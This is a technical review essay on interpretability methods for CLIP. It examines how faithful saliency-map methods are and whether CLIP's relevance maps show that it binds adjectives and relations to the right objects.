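Their remedy, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), deletes a map's highest-ranked pixels from both training and test images, then trains a new network and measures its accuracy. Under this test, several widely used methods were no better than a random ranking. But the retrained network is a different model from the one the map was meant to explain. It can learn to use evidence that the original did not use, and if two regions carry the same information, deleting one may not change accuracy. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in ROAR related to how blurry a map is.

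In *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023) fine-tuned CLIP because retraining it from scratch for every method would take an extremely large amount of computation. Their own method, M2IB, adds noise to the features in one layer and searches for those that must stay clean for image and text to keep matching. For each method, they blanked out the parts of web images that its maps marked as most relevant, fine-tuned CLIP on the result, and measured its loss on intact images. Compared with fine-tuning on undamaged data, the loss was 10.6% higher with M2IB's maps, 7.7% higher with GAME's and 2.3% higher with Grad-CAM's.

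M2IB therefore beats GAME in this test, but it scores worse than GAME in Zhao and colleagues' ImageNet results (−0.028 against 0.025). The reversal could come from the two groups' different CLIP versions, data or tests, or from M2IB's sensitivity to its settings.

The simple deletion test may not compare methods fairly, because their maps damage the image in different patterns. A method with scattered hot spots removes small patches across the whole picture, while one with a compact hot spot cuts out a single hole. Wang and colleagues note that earlier work found the shape of such a hole can itself reveal what was removed. Every method does face the same noise, which is a partly convincing reason to trust the comparison between methods more than the absolute numbers.

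### Randomising the weights

Another check changes the model instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output down, and recomputed the map after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its map looks like the original, the map mostly reflects the image and the network's design.

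Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each step back through the network, hardly changed, and neither did those from its combination with Grad-CAM. Both methods produced maps close to the output of an edge detector, a filter that needs no training. Some other methods gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, so a person judging by eye would have missed that the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely.

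Newer methods can fail too. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the maps from one relevance-propagation variant kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original maps even after the last three feed-forward layers of a classifier were randomized.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the check itself. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that maps from before and after randomisation can stay similar because some structure from the image survives. For example, methods that divide the picture into regions along its visible edges will draw those edges whatever the weights are. High similarity therefore doesn't always mean that a method ignores the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls passing the check necessary but not sufficient.

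M2IB seems to be the only CLIP method with a published weight-randomisation result. Wang and colleagues randomised CLIP's weights from the final projection downwards, and the maps changed for both images and words. They showed this with example pictures and gave no similarity score, which is weak support because Adebayo and colleagues found that judging maps by eye can be misleading. M2IB's mediocre deletion results also illustrate that a method's maps can change with the weights and still rank regions poorly.

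Zhao and colleagues' experiments on Grad-ECLIP don't include the randomisation check. There is some reason to expect the method to pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomisation, and Grad-ECLIP uses ordinary gradients and discards negative values only at the end. However, randomising the text encoder alone would leave Grad-ECLIP's λ and value vectors unchanged, and would show how much of a map's object-like shape depends on the text.

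### Newer methods score higher

Several methods have outperformed Grad-ECLIP since 2025. *Multi-Modal Interpretability for Enhanced Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a small improvement on ImageNet deletion, to 0.235. Agarwal and colleagues achieved a larger improvement with CCI, a method that groups similar patches into clusters, blocks attention to one cluster in every layer, and records how much the score drops. On ImageNet, CCI scored 0.181 for deletion and 0.418 for insertion, a difference of 0.237.

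CCI builds its map without adding noise to the image, which avoids part of Hooker and colleagues' objection, although the tests that rank it still add noise. Its formula also keeps negative values, so a cluster counts as evidence against the text if blocking it raises the score. Grad-ECLIP discards this kind of evidence. But CCI gives every patch in a cluster the same value, so the map can't distinguish a red cube from a blue one if both fall into the same cluster.

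In *PhaseWin*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare methods that divide an image into 50 regions and search directly for the best order in which to show or remove them. At each step, a greedy search tries every remaining region and picks the one that does most to raise the class probability when shown and lower it when removed. On 5,000 images that CLIP's larger ViT-L/14 version classified correctly, greedy search scored 0.139 on deletion and 0.824 on insertion, against 0.279 and 0.649 for Grad-ECLIP. It needed about 1,736 runs of the model per image. PhaseWin, a faster version, came close to greedy search's scores with about 872 runs.

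Greedy search optimises almost exactly what the deletion and insertion tests measure, so its high scores are not independent evidence of faithfulness. A third measure in the same comparison, μ-fidelity, measures how well the total relevance of a random group of regions predicts the fall in score when they are removed. The best method on μ-fidelity was a form of gradient averaging (0.189) that came last on both deletion and insertion. Greedy search scored 0.174 and Grad-ECLIP 0.160. Insertion and deletion results don't always agree either, and *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) found weaker agreement between them on a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder.

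### The same prompt, bound or unbound

A reader's conclusions about CLIP can depend on the method used to make the map. In Zhao and colleagues' examples, Grad-ECLIP's map for "holding" highlights the area around a person's hands, which suggests that CLIP links the verb to the right place. M2IB's and MaskCLIP's maps don't pick out the action, even though the image, word and score are the same, so a reader who saw only those maps might conclude that CLIP doesn't make this link.

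The worked examples for "red cube" can be misread in the same way. A reader might conclude that CLIP had tied "red" to the cube because Grad-ECLIP's map leaves the sphere blank, or that it hadn't because GAME's map slightly highlights the sphere.

Zhao and colleagues sensibly recommend using the method with the best faithfulness results, but those results are averages over 50,000 photographs and class names, so they don't show that one map of "red cube" is right. When two methods disagree about that map, a reader can cover the sphere, then the cube, and compare CLIP's scores for the phrase, although covered images are unusual and this could itself affect the scores.

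## What happens to the map when an adjective or verb is added to a noun?

Zhao and colleagues used Grad-ECLIP to compare CLIP's map for a phrase such as "young horse" with its maps for "young" and "horse". The phrase map was close to the sum of the two word maps, and they infer that CLIP breaks a phrase into concepts and adds them up. But a model that never connects an adjective with its noun could produce the same result, and much of the result follows from the way Grad-ECLIP computes its maps.

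### From "horse" to "young horse"

Colour words move the highlighting to the right toy in the picture of three toys, but other words have a weaker effect. In a picture of several horses, "young horse" strengthens the highlighting on the young one, but the other horses stay highlighted. In a skiing picture, adding the verb "stand" to "skis" highlights the person's legs along with the skis. The legs belong to the skier, so this map looks like the maps for "stand" and "skis" laid over each other.

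Zhao and colleagues also tried words that didn't fit the picture. None of the horses is white, and the map for "white" highlights nothing, but the map for "white horse" still highlights the horse. The maps for mismatched phrases with "skis" and "sheep" also mostly highlighted the thing that was in the picture.

To measure this, Zhao and colleagues took 60 random photographs from COCO's validation set and chose three words for each: a base noun, a word that matched the picture and a word that didn't. For the horse picture, the words were "horse", "young" and "white". The added words were adjectives for 30 photographs and verbs for the other 30. They then combined the two word maps in three ways: adding them, multiplying them, and taking the larger value at each position. For each combination, they computed the cosine with the phrase map. The cosine is 1 if the combined map and the phrase map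 have the same shape, even if one is much stronger than the other.

| Combination | Adjective, matched | Verb, matched | Adjective, mismatched | Verb, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.948 | 0.976 |
| Larger value | 0.962 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.971 |
| Product | 0.787 | 0.723 | 0.581 | 0.540 |

The sum came closest in every column, and its advantage over each of the other two was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

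The study also divided CLIP's scores for each phrase and each added word by its score for the noun alone. Most matched phrases scored higher than the noun, and the added word's relative score accounted for 61% of the variation in the phrase's relative score (R² = 0.61). Mismatched phrases usually scored slightly lower than the noun but higher than the mismatched word, and the word's relative score accounted for only 11% of the variation (R² = 0.11).

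Zhao and colleagues conclude that CLIP separates a phrase into words and uses each word to match the phrase to an image. If one word has no counterpart in the image, the match depends mainly on the other word. They suggest this could be why CLIP is strong at zero-shot classification, which means classifying images without labelled training examples of the categories.

### How impressive is a cosine of 0.975?

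Two relevance maps can have a high cosine even if they are unrelated, because the positive-part step leaves no negative values. For example, if every value in both maps were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average product of a value from each map would be 1/4 and the average square would be 1/3, so the expected cosine would be about (1/4) / (1/3) = 0.75.

By the same calculation, if a phrase map and two word maps were all unrelated, the phrase map would have a cosine of about 0.80 with the sum of the word maps, 0.82 with the larger of their two values at each point, and 0.65 with their product. Multiplication scores lowest even when the maps are only noise, so the arithmetic explains part of its poor result in the table.

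The true baseline could be lower or higher than 0.75, because real maps are not uniform noise. If a random half of the values in each map were zero, the expected cosine between two unrelated maps would fall to 0.375. But all the Grad-ECLIP maps of one picture use the same λ and value vectors, which should make even the maps for unrelated words somewhat alike.

The sum's lead over the larger value is also small, between 0.004 and 0.016. Under addition, relevance builds up where both words apply, as on the young horse, while taking the larger value keeps only the stronger word's relevance at each point. The low p-value shows that the sum is consistently better, but by so little that the maps barely distinguish the two rules.

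The most important control is to compare the phrase's map with the map for the noun alone. If "young horse" had a cosine of 0.97 with "horse", adding the map for "young" would explain almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues include this comparison in a scatter plot but give no averages for it. They report that the maps for mismatched phrases have a similarity near 1 with the noun's map. For these phrases, the noun's map alone seems to match the phrase's map about as well as the sum does. For "white horse", the two comparisons are identical because the map for "white" is blank and adds nothing to the map for "horse". For matched phrases, reporting an average for the noun alone alongside the 0.975 would show how much the adjective contributes.

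A smaller problem with the regressions is that both axes divide by the noun's score, so a photograph with an unusually low noun score will have high values on both. This creates some correlation by itself. The mismatched phrases have the same denominators but show only a weak trend, so the shared denominator probably doesn't account for most of the 0.61.

### "Red sphere" with no red sphere in the picture

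Even a perfect cosine similarity with the right controls would not show whether the model binds an adjective to its noun. For example, the text "red sphere" could be paired with two pictures, one showing a red sphere and a blue cube, and the other a red cube and a blue sphere. The table gives invented relevance values for each object, first for a model that adds up the words and then for a model with binding.

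| | Red sphere | Blue cube | Total | Red cube | Blue sphere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "sphere" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "red sphere", adding model | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "red sphere", binding model | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The adding model works like the point-counting scorer described earlier and gives both pictures the same total, even though its maps differ. The relevance is all on one object in the first picture and split between two in the second.

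In the first picture, the two models' maps are identical. In the second, the binding model has a lower total, but its map, (0.2, 0.2), has the same shape as the sum of the word maps, (0.5, 0.5), so the cosine between them is exactly 1. Zhao and colleagues' measure would therefore show perfect addition in both models and both pictures, because a cosine ignores the overall size of the values, which is the only sign that one of these models has binding.

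The mismatched phrases in the study don't fill this gap, because a test of binding needs a wrong adjective that fits something else in the picture, as "red" fits the cube. In the "white horse" example, the map for "white" highlights nothing, so the word has no other object to attach to. A picture of a brown horse beside a white fence would be a better test.

### Why Grad-ECLIP's maps add up

Grad-ECLIP's formula alone makes additive maps likely. Zhao and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their definitions in a few lines.

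Let t be the text vector and f the image vector, both scaled to length 1, so that the score is S = f · t. Grad-ECLIP's channel weight w_c is the derivative of this score with respect to channel c of the last attention output, o_cls. The text vector doesn't depend on o_cls, so only f changes:

w_c = ∂S/∂o_cls[c] = Σ_d J_dc t_d, with J_dc = ∂f_d/∂o_cls[c]

Here J_dc is the rate at which entry d of the image vector changes with channel c. Putting this into the formula for patch i, before the positive-part step, gives

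h_i = Σ_c w_c λ_i v_ic = Σ_d (λ_i Σ_c J_dc v_ic) t_d = b_i · t

The vector b_i stands for everything in the brackets. The encoder computes λ, v and J from the image alone, so b_i is the same for every text. Before the positive-part step, the relevance of patch i is the dot product of b_i with the text vector t, so a Grad-ECLIP map is linear in t.

Now write the phrase vector as a weighted sum of the two word vectors plus whatever is left over:

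t_phrase = α t_adj + β t_noun + r

It follows that

h_i(phrase) = α h_i(adj) + β h_i(noun) + b_i · r

This holds exactly for every patch of every picture, so if the leftover r is small, the maps have to be nearly additive whatever the picture shows. Additive maps therefore largely reflect the fact that CLIP's text encoder gives a phrase a vector close to a weighted sum of the vectors for its words. They contain little information about how CLIP processed the horses. This would also explain why the maps for phrases that don't match the picture add up almost as well as the maps for phrases that do.

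The score is also linear in the text vector, so S(phrase) = α S(adj) + β S(noun) + f · r. The regressions on scores therefore measure the same property in another way. They would be noisy because α, β and r can differ from phrase to phrase.

The argument also applies to MaskCLIP, and to Grad-CAM before it sets negative values to zero, because both are linear in the text vector, with coefficients that depend only on the image. It doesn't apply to GAME, which removes negative products in every head and multiplies the results across layers.

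An additive map doesn't prove that r is small. ViT-B/16 has 196 patches, and its text vectors have 512 entries. The 196 vectors b_i can't span that 512-dimensional space, so r could be large in directions that don't affect the map.

### What signed addition can explain

The positive-part step hides how much addition can change the map. In this invented example with three toys, a patch that is clearly another colour counts against "red".

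| | Red toy | Blue toy | Green toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "toy", before the positive-part step | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "red", before the positive-part step | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 |
| **Map for "red toy"** | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the two finished word maps | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Plain addition can produce the map for "red toy", which highlights exactly the right toy, so binding isn't needed to explain even the example that most resembles it. Addition also explains the horse example if "young" adds some relevance to the young horse and takes only a little away from the adult horses.

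The last two rows have a cosine of 0.85, even though the underlying values add up perfectly. The step alone can therefore lower the cosine below 1, and it may explain some of the gap between 0.948 and 1 for mismatched adjectives.

The step may also explain why the map for "white" is blank. If the word counted against every part of the picture, adding "white" would lower the score while the map stayed warm on the horse. Mismatched phrases usually scored below the noun alone, which fits this explanation.

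### Are phrase vectors really sums?

The derivation moves the question from maps to text vectors, and there is direct work on those. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, studied whether the vectors of phrases built from a grid of words, such as {red, blue, green} × {bike, house}, fit the pattern

u(colour, object) ≈ u_0 + u_colour + u_object

Here u_0 is the average of all the phrase vectors in the grid. The colour vector for "red" is the average over all phrases that contain "red", minus u_0, and the object vectors are computed the same way. If the pattern holds exactly, changing "red" to "blue" shifts the phrase vector by the same amount for a bike as for a house.

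When Trager and colleagues plotted such grids in three dimensions, the edges were roughly parallel, as the pattern predicts. They then tested whether the sums could replace the phrase vectors in classification, using CLIP's ViT-L/14 version. The MIT-States dataset has 115 adjectives and 245 objects, which make 28,175 possible phrases. With a separate vector for every phrase, CLIP chose the right adjective and object for 7.7% of the images. With sums built from only 360 vectors, one per adjective and one per object, it did so for 11.5%. On UT Zappos, a dataset of shoes, using the sums lowered accuracy from 12.4% to 10.8%. The sums seem good enough to replace the phrase vectors in this task, but because the accuracies are so low, the test gives only a rough indication of how closely the two match.

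Trager and colleagues call the summed vectors "ideal words", which differ from the vectors CLIP gives to the actual words. With real words, in texts such as "image of a red object" and "image of a bike", accuracy was 10.0% on MIT-States and 8.4% on UT Zappos, both lower than with ideal words. Zhao and colleagues added the maps of real words, so the ideal-word results only partly support theirs.

If the vectors for single words also contain a shared part similar to u_0, every map of a picture includes the same component, b_i · u_0, whatever the text. This would raise the cosine between any two maps of that picture, including maps for unrelated words.

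Some phrases fit the pattern less well. Trager and colleagues give "green house" as an example, because "house" changes the meaning of "green". They used an image generator to make pictures from the phrase and from the sum of its ideal words. In the pictures made from the sum, "green" meant the colour. Phrases like this would be a harder test of additive maps than "young horse".

### What exact addition would rule out

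Trager and colleagues also prove that phrase vectors are exact sums if and only if the adjective and the noun are independent given the image, under the probabilities that CLIP's scores define. Independence causes no binding problem for a picture of a single red cube. But for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, if red and blue are equally likely and so are cube and sphere, independence gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, even though "red sphere" and "blue cube" are wrong.

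The same point follows from the scores. If phrase vectors were exact sums, then for every image

S("red cube") + S("blue sphere") = S("red sphere") + S("blue cube")

because both sides add up the same vectors. The two correct phrases can't both score higher than the two wrong ones, since the left side would then be larger. Any binding that CLIP achieves on phrases like these has to come from the leftover r.

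The phrase study's results allow for some leftover of this kind. A cosine of 0.975 means that about 5% of the phrase map's squared size is outside the sum of the word maps, and a cosine of 0.948 leaves about 10%. This remainder mixes r with the effects of the positive-part step and of unequal weights α and β. Even a small r could be enough for binding, because CLIP picks the caption with the higher score, however small the difference. An average cosine can't show whether r points in a useful direction. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) found information about binding in CLIP's caption vectors, although CLIP chose between correct and swapped captions at close to chance.

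### Does addition explain zero-shot ability?

Zhao and colleagues' suggestion about zero-shot ability has better support than their maps alone provide. In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP's image vectors for pictures of single objects in three shapes and three colours. They averaged these vectors to get one for "red", one for "sphere", and so on. A linear model then used an image's similarity to "red" and to "sphere" to detect red spheres, and likewise for the other combinations. Averaged over the combinations, its precision was 1.000 in the paper's table and 0.971 in its text, against 0.568 with random vectors. Because each picture contained only one object, the task did not require binding, that is, working out which colour belonged to which shape.

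Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give a theoretical reason why addition might help. They consider linear classifiers that learn concepts from some combinations and must then recognise them in the rest. If the classifiers succeed on every combination, and make the same predictions whichever permitted training set they learned from, each image vector must be a sum of one part per concept. The parts for different concepts must also vary in perpendicular directions. The proof covers concepts with two values each, and requiring identical predictions is an idealisation.

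Real models meet these conditions only partly. In the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, sums of concept vectors explained 40% to 60% of the variation in image vectors, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Models with a higher share were better at recognising concepts in combinations their classifiers had not been trained on. This is a correlation across models, so it doesn't show that making a model more additive would improve it. DINO learns from images without captions, so its additive structure can't come from breaking phrases into words.

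Uselis and colleagues describe each image by a list of concept values and note that such a list leaves out which attribute belongs to which object. Their result therefore supports one kind of compositionality, using addition to recognise a familiar colour on an unfamiliar object. A model with this additive structure could still fail completely at binding when there are two objects. More recently, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) use the additive structure in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* to describe an image by comparing its vector with the text vectors of many separate concepts. Their method explicitly relies on the bag-of-words character of models like CLIP.

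## Which attributes does CLIP tie to the right object?

CLIP's relevance maps highlight colours more reliably than shapes, materials or sizes, and they hardly respond to words for location. But much of the evidence concerns only whether CLIP can find an attribute such as "red" in a picture, which is easier than tying the attribute to the right object.

### Five kinds of attribute in rendered scenes

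CLEVR is a collection of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain background. Each object has one of eight colours, one of two materials and one of two sizes. Zhao and colleagues took 50 of these pictures, outlined the objects with the segmentation model SAM (Segment Anything) and checked the outlines by hand. They computed Grad-ECLIP maps for texts that name an attribute and compared each map with a mask that is 1 inside the objects with that attribute and 0 everywhere else.

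The cosine between map and mask was 0.665 for colour, 0.596 for shape, 0.577 for material, 0.465 for size and 0.276 for location.

Texts that combined words gave the same result. The map for "small cube" was close to the map for "cube", so it didn't single out the small one. The map for "left red thing" was close to the map for "red", and adding "left" to "sphere" didn't change the map.

CLIP may use the added word even if the map doesn't change. Grad-ECLIP is linear in the text vector before its positive-part step, so "small" could add the same amount of relevance to every cube, raising the score without changing the shape of the map. Comparing the scores for the two texts would show whether this had happened.

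CLIP's failure on "left" is more surprising than its failure on "small", because a model could pick out the left sphere without any binding. It could give relevance to everything on the left of the picture and to every sphere, then add the two. Such addition is enough to explain the "red toy" map. The low figure for location therefore suggests that CLIP doesn't connect "left" with a region of the picture, so it has nothing to bind to the sphere.

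### How much of the ranking comes from the masks?

The five cosines are hard to compare because the masks differ in size and in how many objects they include. If a map highlights all n solids equally and ignores the attribute, and k of them are targets with outlines of the same size, its cosine with the mask is

cosine = k / (√n √k) = √(k/n)

The table applies this to an invented scene with six solids, in which each attribute's values are spread about evenly.

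| Attribute | Reported cosine | Values in CLEVR | Targets among six solids | Cosine of a map that ignores the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.665 | 8 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Shape | 0.596 | 3 | 2 | 0.58 |
| Material | 0.577 | 2 | 3 | 0.71 |
| Size | 0.465 | 2 | 3 | 0.45 for "small", 0.89 for "large" |

The figures for size assume that a large solid covers four times the area of a small one. Real maps are blurrier than the ideal ones and spill over the outlines, so a real map that ignored the attribute would score below the value in the last column. Even so, colour is the only attribute whose reported cosine is well above the baseline, although a colour text usually has the fewest targets. Correcting for the masks would probably widen colour's lead and could easily change the order of shape, material and size.

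Location isn't in the table because its baseline depends on whether "left" means one solid or half of the solids. A flat map would score 0.276 if the targets covered about 8% of the picture.

Zhao and colleagues' table also lists correlations, which are tiny. The one for colour is 0.042. The paper doesn't define them, and they don't fit the cosines if they are ordinary pixel-by-pixel correlations between map and mask. For a single picture in which the mask covers a fraction f of the area, the cosine and the correlation r must satisfy

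cosine² ≤ f + r²(1 − f)

With a cosine of 0.665 and a correlation of 0.042, f would have to be at least 0.44, but solids of one colour don't cover 44% of a typical CLEVR scene. If they covered 5%, a cosine of 0.665 would normally go with a correlation between 0.6 and 0.7. Either the correlations measure something else or one set of figures contains an error, which is a reason to trust the ranking less.

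### Finding a colour and binding it

Even with perfect masks, a text that names only an attribute tests only localisation. If the text is "red", the map just has to highlight whatever is red, because there is no noun for "red" to attach to. A model that counts word matches without connecting the words to each other could therefore get a cosine of 1.

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) tests binding in image generators used as classifiers. Each picture shows an object and a distractor. The correct text follows the pattern "a wooden chair and another object", and the wrong text gives the chair the distractor's material. The study does this for colour, characteristic parts, material, shape, size and temperature. The same design would work on CLEVR, with "red cube" and "blue cube" as the texts for a picture of a red cube beside a blue sphere.

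Strong detection of colour can also interfere with recognising objects. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder on pictures of fruit. The model classified 81.02% of the ordinary pictures correctly, but only 51.25% of a set with altered colours. Given a yellow eggplant, its predictions shifted towards yellow things such as lemons. This fits Zhao and colleagues' guess, from their banana maps, that CLIP relies on colour more than shape. A model like this would do well on the colour part of the CLEVR test, but that result would be weak evidence that it ties colours to the right objects.

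### A green square that isn't there

In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) came closer to testing binding by using a text that combines features of two different objects. One of their pictures contains a red square and a green circle. They first computed Grad-CAM maps for CLIP ViT-L/14, then looked for the cause of binding failures in the image encoder's neurons.

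In a picture containing a red square and a green circle, the relevance map for "a green circle" highlights the green circle. The map for "a green square", which the picture doesn't contain, highlights both objects. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues call this a binding problem. In their view, CLIP detects the colour and the shape separately and should have suppressed both partial matches when the full combination was missing.

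But as in the "red sphere" example, a model that binds attributes to objects could produce the same map and differ only in giving the text a lower score. A map therefore can't replace comparing the scores of "a green square" on this picture and on one with a real green square and a red circle.

Evidence also suggests that the image encoder represents which colour belongs to which shape. Koishigarina and colleagues made pictures of green spheres and red cubes, and added a single red sphere to some of the pictures. The red sphere brings no new colour or shape, so a list of the features present would hardly change. Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors still detected it with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. If the green-square map reflects a failure of binding, the image encoder is not necessarily the cause.

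### A dog behind a pot

The second picture shows a dog behind a flower pot. For "a dog", the map concentrates on the dog, especially its snout, face and paws. For "a dog behind a pot", it scatters over the dog, the pot and the background. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues conclude that CLIP can't interpret the relation.

It's hard to say what the right map would have been. The text includes the word "pot", so relevance on the pot is reasonable, and the evidence for "behind" presumably includes both objects and the edge where one hides the other. Only the relevance on the background looks like an error. A map of the same picture for "a pot behind a dog", which reverses the roles of the two objects, would have helped. Nearly identical maps and scores for the two texts would have suggested that CLIP doesn't use the word order.

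The case study also discusses only two pictures and four texts, so its maps can't show how often CLIP fails. Grad-CAM did badly in Zhao and colleagues' faithfulness and pointing tests, and it marked unrelated points even for single nouns, so the scatter may come from Grad-CAM rather than from CLIP.

The choice of layer adds to the doubt. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues describe recording features and gradients at the image encoder's final feed-forward layer. The patch vectors there have no effect on CLIP's score and therefore no gradient, so the maps should be blank, but they aren't. Perhaps the code included the class token when it averaged the gradients. The channel weights would then come from the class token alone, and the map would apply them to the patch features. The result would resemble a similarity map more than an explanation of CLIP's output.

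The paper also describes the gradient both as the gradient of the text's similarity score and as the gradient of its probability. The probability depends on the other texts in the list, so the two gradients can give different maps for the same text.

### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found that CLIP's maps handle spatial terms poorly, but they tested different kinds of terms. "Left" in CLEVR can describe where one object is in the picture. "Behind" describes where two objects are relative to each other in depth, so no single region of the picture corresponds to it. A model could learn "left" and still fail on "behind". The two results therefore agree only loosely, and CLEVR provides most of the evidence because the other result is a single Grad-CAM map.

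The results for colour are compatible, although it was the best attribute in CLEVR and went wrong in "a green square". In the CLEVR test, a text such as "red" had a target in the picture, and the map had to highlight it. In the other test, no object matched the whole text, and two objects each matched half. The green circle lit up because it is green, so the map located the colour correctly there as well. CLIP can be good at finding green and still have no way to require that the green object be a square.

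### Two objects of the same kind

*Investigating Compositional Challenges in Vision-Language Models for Visual Grounding* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests maps on its own benchmark, ARPGrounding, in which the right answer depends on how the words combine. Each of the 11,425 samples is a photograph with boxes around two objects and one text for each object.

- In the 6,632 *attribute* samples, the objects belong to the same class and differ in an attribute, such as a brown dog and a black dog.
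- In the 370 *relation* samples, the objects again belong to the same class, and the texts differ only in how each one relates to a third object.
- In the 4,423 *priority* samples, the texts name the same two objects in opposite order, as in "pot behind dog" and a text that begins with the dog. The map should favour whichever object is the subject of the phrase.

For each text, Zeng and colleagues averaged the map's values inside each box. A sample counts as correct only if the first object's box has the higher average for the first text and the second object's box has the higher average for the second text. Random choices would be correct in 25% of samples.

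| Model | Attribute | Relation | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 42.78% | 9.19% | 11.24% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned to give distinct maps | 44.56% | 13.24% | 21.30% |
| ALBEF | 61.25% | 29.19% | 14.94% |
| Grounding DINO-B | 47.03% | 13.78% | 25.68% |

ALBEF has extra layers in which image and text attend to each other. Grounding DINO is an object detector trained on labelled boxes, and Zeng and colleagues scored it by the box it drew. CLIP's result for attributes is well above chance and not far below the detector's. Both objects are of the same class, so the noun applies equally to each, and the adjective must have moved the relevance in many of these photographs.

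This still doesn't require binding. As with the red toy, plain addition would be enough to favour the brown dog, and the benchmark doesn't require images to show a black dog next to some other object that is brown. The attribute samples do show that an adjective can determine which of two objects CLIP's maps highlight. The single-attribute texts in CLEVR didn't test adjectives combined with nouns.

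Zeng and colleagues compared four models, including CLIP, by their maps. The models did relatively well on colour and material, worse on actions and states, and worst on size. The results for colour and size match those from CLEVR, though Zeng and colleagues used real photographs and a different method. They suggest that size is hard because an object's apparent size depends on the camera angle and distance. "Small" also means small for that kind of object, so you can't tell whether a dog is small from a patch that shows only part of it.

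### Why the relation scores are below chance

The score of 9.19% is more likely to come from CLIP giving one object more relevance whichever text is used than from CLIP being systematically wrong about relations. The scoring rule always counts such samples as failures. Suppose they make up a share s of all samples, and in the rest CLIP is as likely to get both texts right as both wrong. The score is then (1 − s)/2, so 9.19% gives s = 82%, and the priority score of 11.24% gives s = 78%. Under these assumptions, the same object got more relevance with both texts in about four out of five samples, much as the word "left" changed nothing in the map for "sphere".

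Other results in the paper support this. For the ten most common object pairs in the priority samples, CLIP's maps tended to favour one kind of object over the other, whatever the phrase. The fine-tuning in the table, which penalises overlap between the maps for two texts, nearly doubled the priority score but left it below 25%. The maps therefore became more different without clearly favouring the right noun.

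Part of the insensitivity may come from how Zeng and colleagues computed the maps. According to the supplement to *Investigating Compositional Challenges in Vision-Language Models for Visual Grounding* (2024), they multiplied the last layer's attention weights by their gradients. The paper calls this Grad-CAM, but it is close to a one-layer version of GAME. Since the attention weights don't depend on the text, a dog that gets much more attention than the pot can get higher relevance for both phrases, even if the gradients change with the word order.

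The maps were also coarse. Zeng and colleagues used ViT-B/32, which divides the picture into a 7 × 7 grid, so each patch covers about 2% of it. The benchmark allows objects as small as 0.05% of the picture, so two small objects can share a patch. Running the same samples with Grad-ECLIP on a finer grid would show how much of the result comes from CLIP rather than from the coarse maps.

Tan, Feng and Du (2026), in *CREG*, studied a more general difficulty with spatial words in newer models that answer questions about images. They measured the direction from a reference object to the relevance in a map and compared it with the true direction to the target. On three sets of photographs, the best explanation methods for Qwen2-VL-7B were off by 47° to 61° on average, against about 90° for random maps. A map made without any model, by filling in the target's bounding box, was off by only 14° to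 33°.

A map can fill the box without any information about the relation, so even one that points in the right direction may show only that CLIP located the target. A poor map is also ambiguous, because Tan and colleagues found that newer models and extra training could improve the answers to spatial questions while the maps stayed the same or got worse. They limit their conclusion to what current explanation methods reveal, and the same caution applies to CLIP's maps for "left" and "behind".

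## Can a map show which word goes with which region?

A relevance map for a whole caption gives each region a single value, which combines the region's match with every word. Word importance likewise gives each word a single value for the whole image. Both are first-order attributions, and even when both are exactly right, they can't show which word CLIP matched with which region. Showing that requires a second-order attribution, which gives a value to each word-region pair.

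### Two tables with the same sums

Suppose a picture shows a red cube and a blue sphere, and the caption is "red cube and blue sphere". The tables give invented contributions to the score for the two colour words in two different models.

| Model A | Cube region | Sphere region | Word importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| "blue" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Image map** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

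| Model B | Cube region | Sphere region | Word importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "blue" | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Image map** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A region's value on the image map is the sum of its column, and a word's importance is the sum of its row. Model B has the colours the wrong way round, but its map, word importances and total are the same as model A's.

The gap grows with the size of the table. A caption of five words and an image of 196 patches make 980 pairs. The two first-order explanations supply 201 sums, one of which is redundant because the row sums and the column sums have the same total. That leaves 780 values free to vary without changing either explanation.

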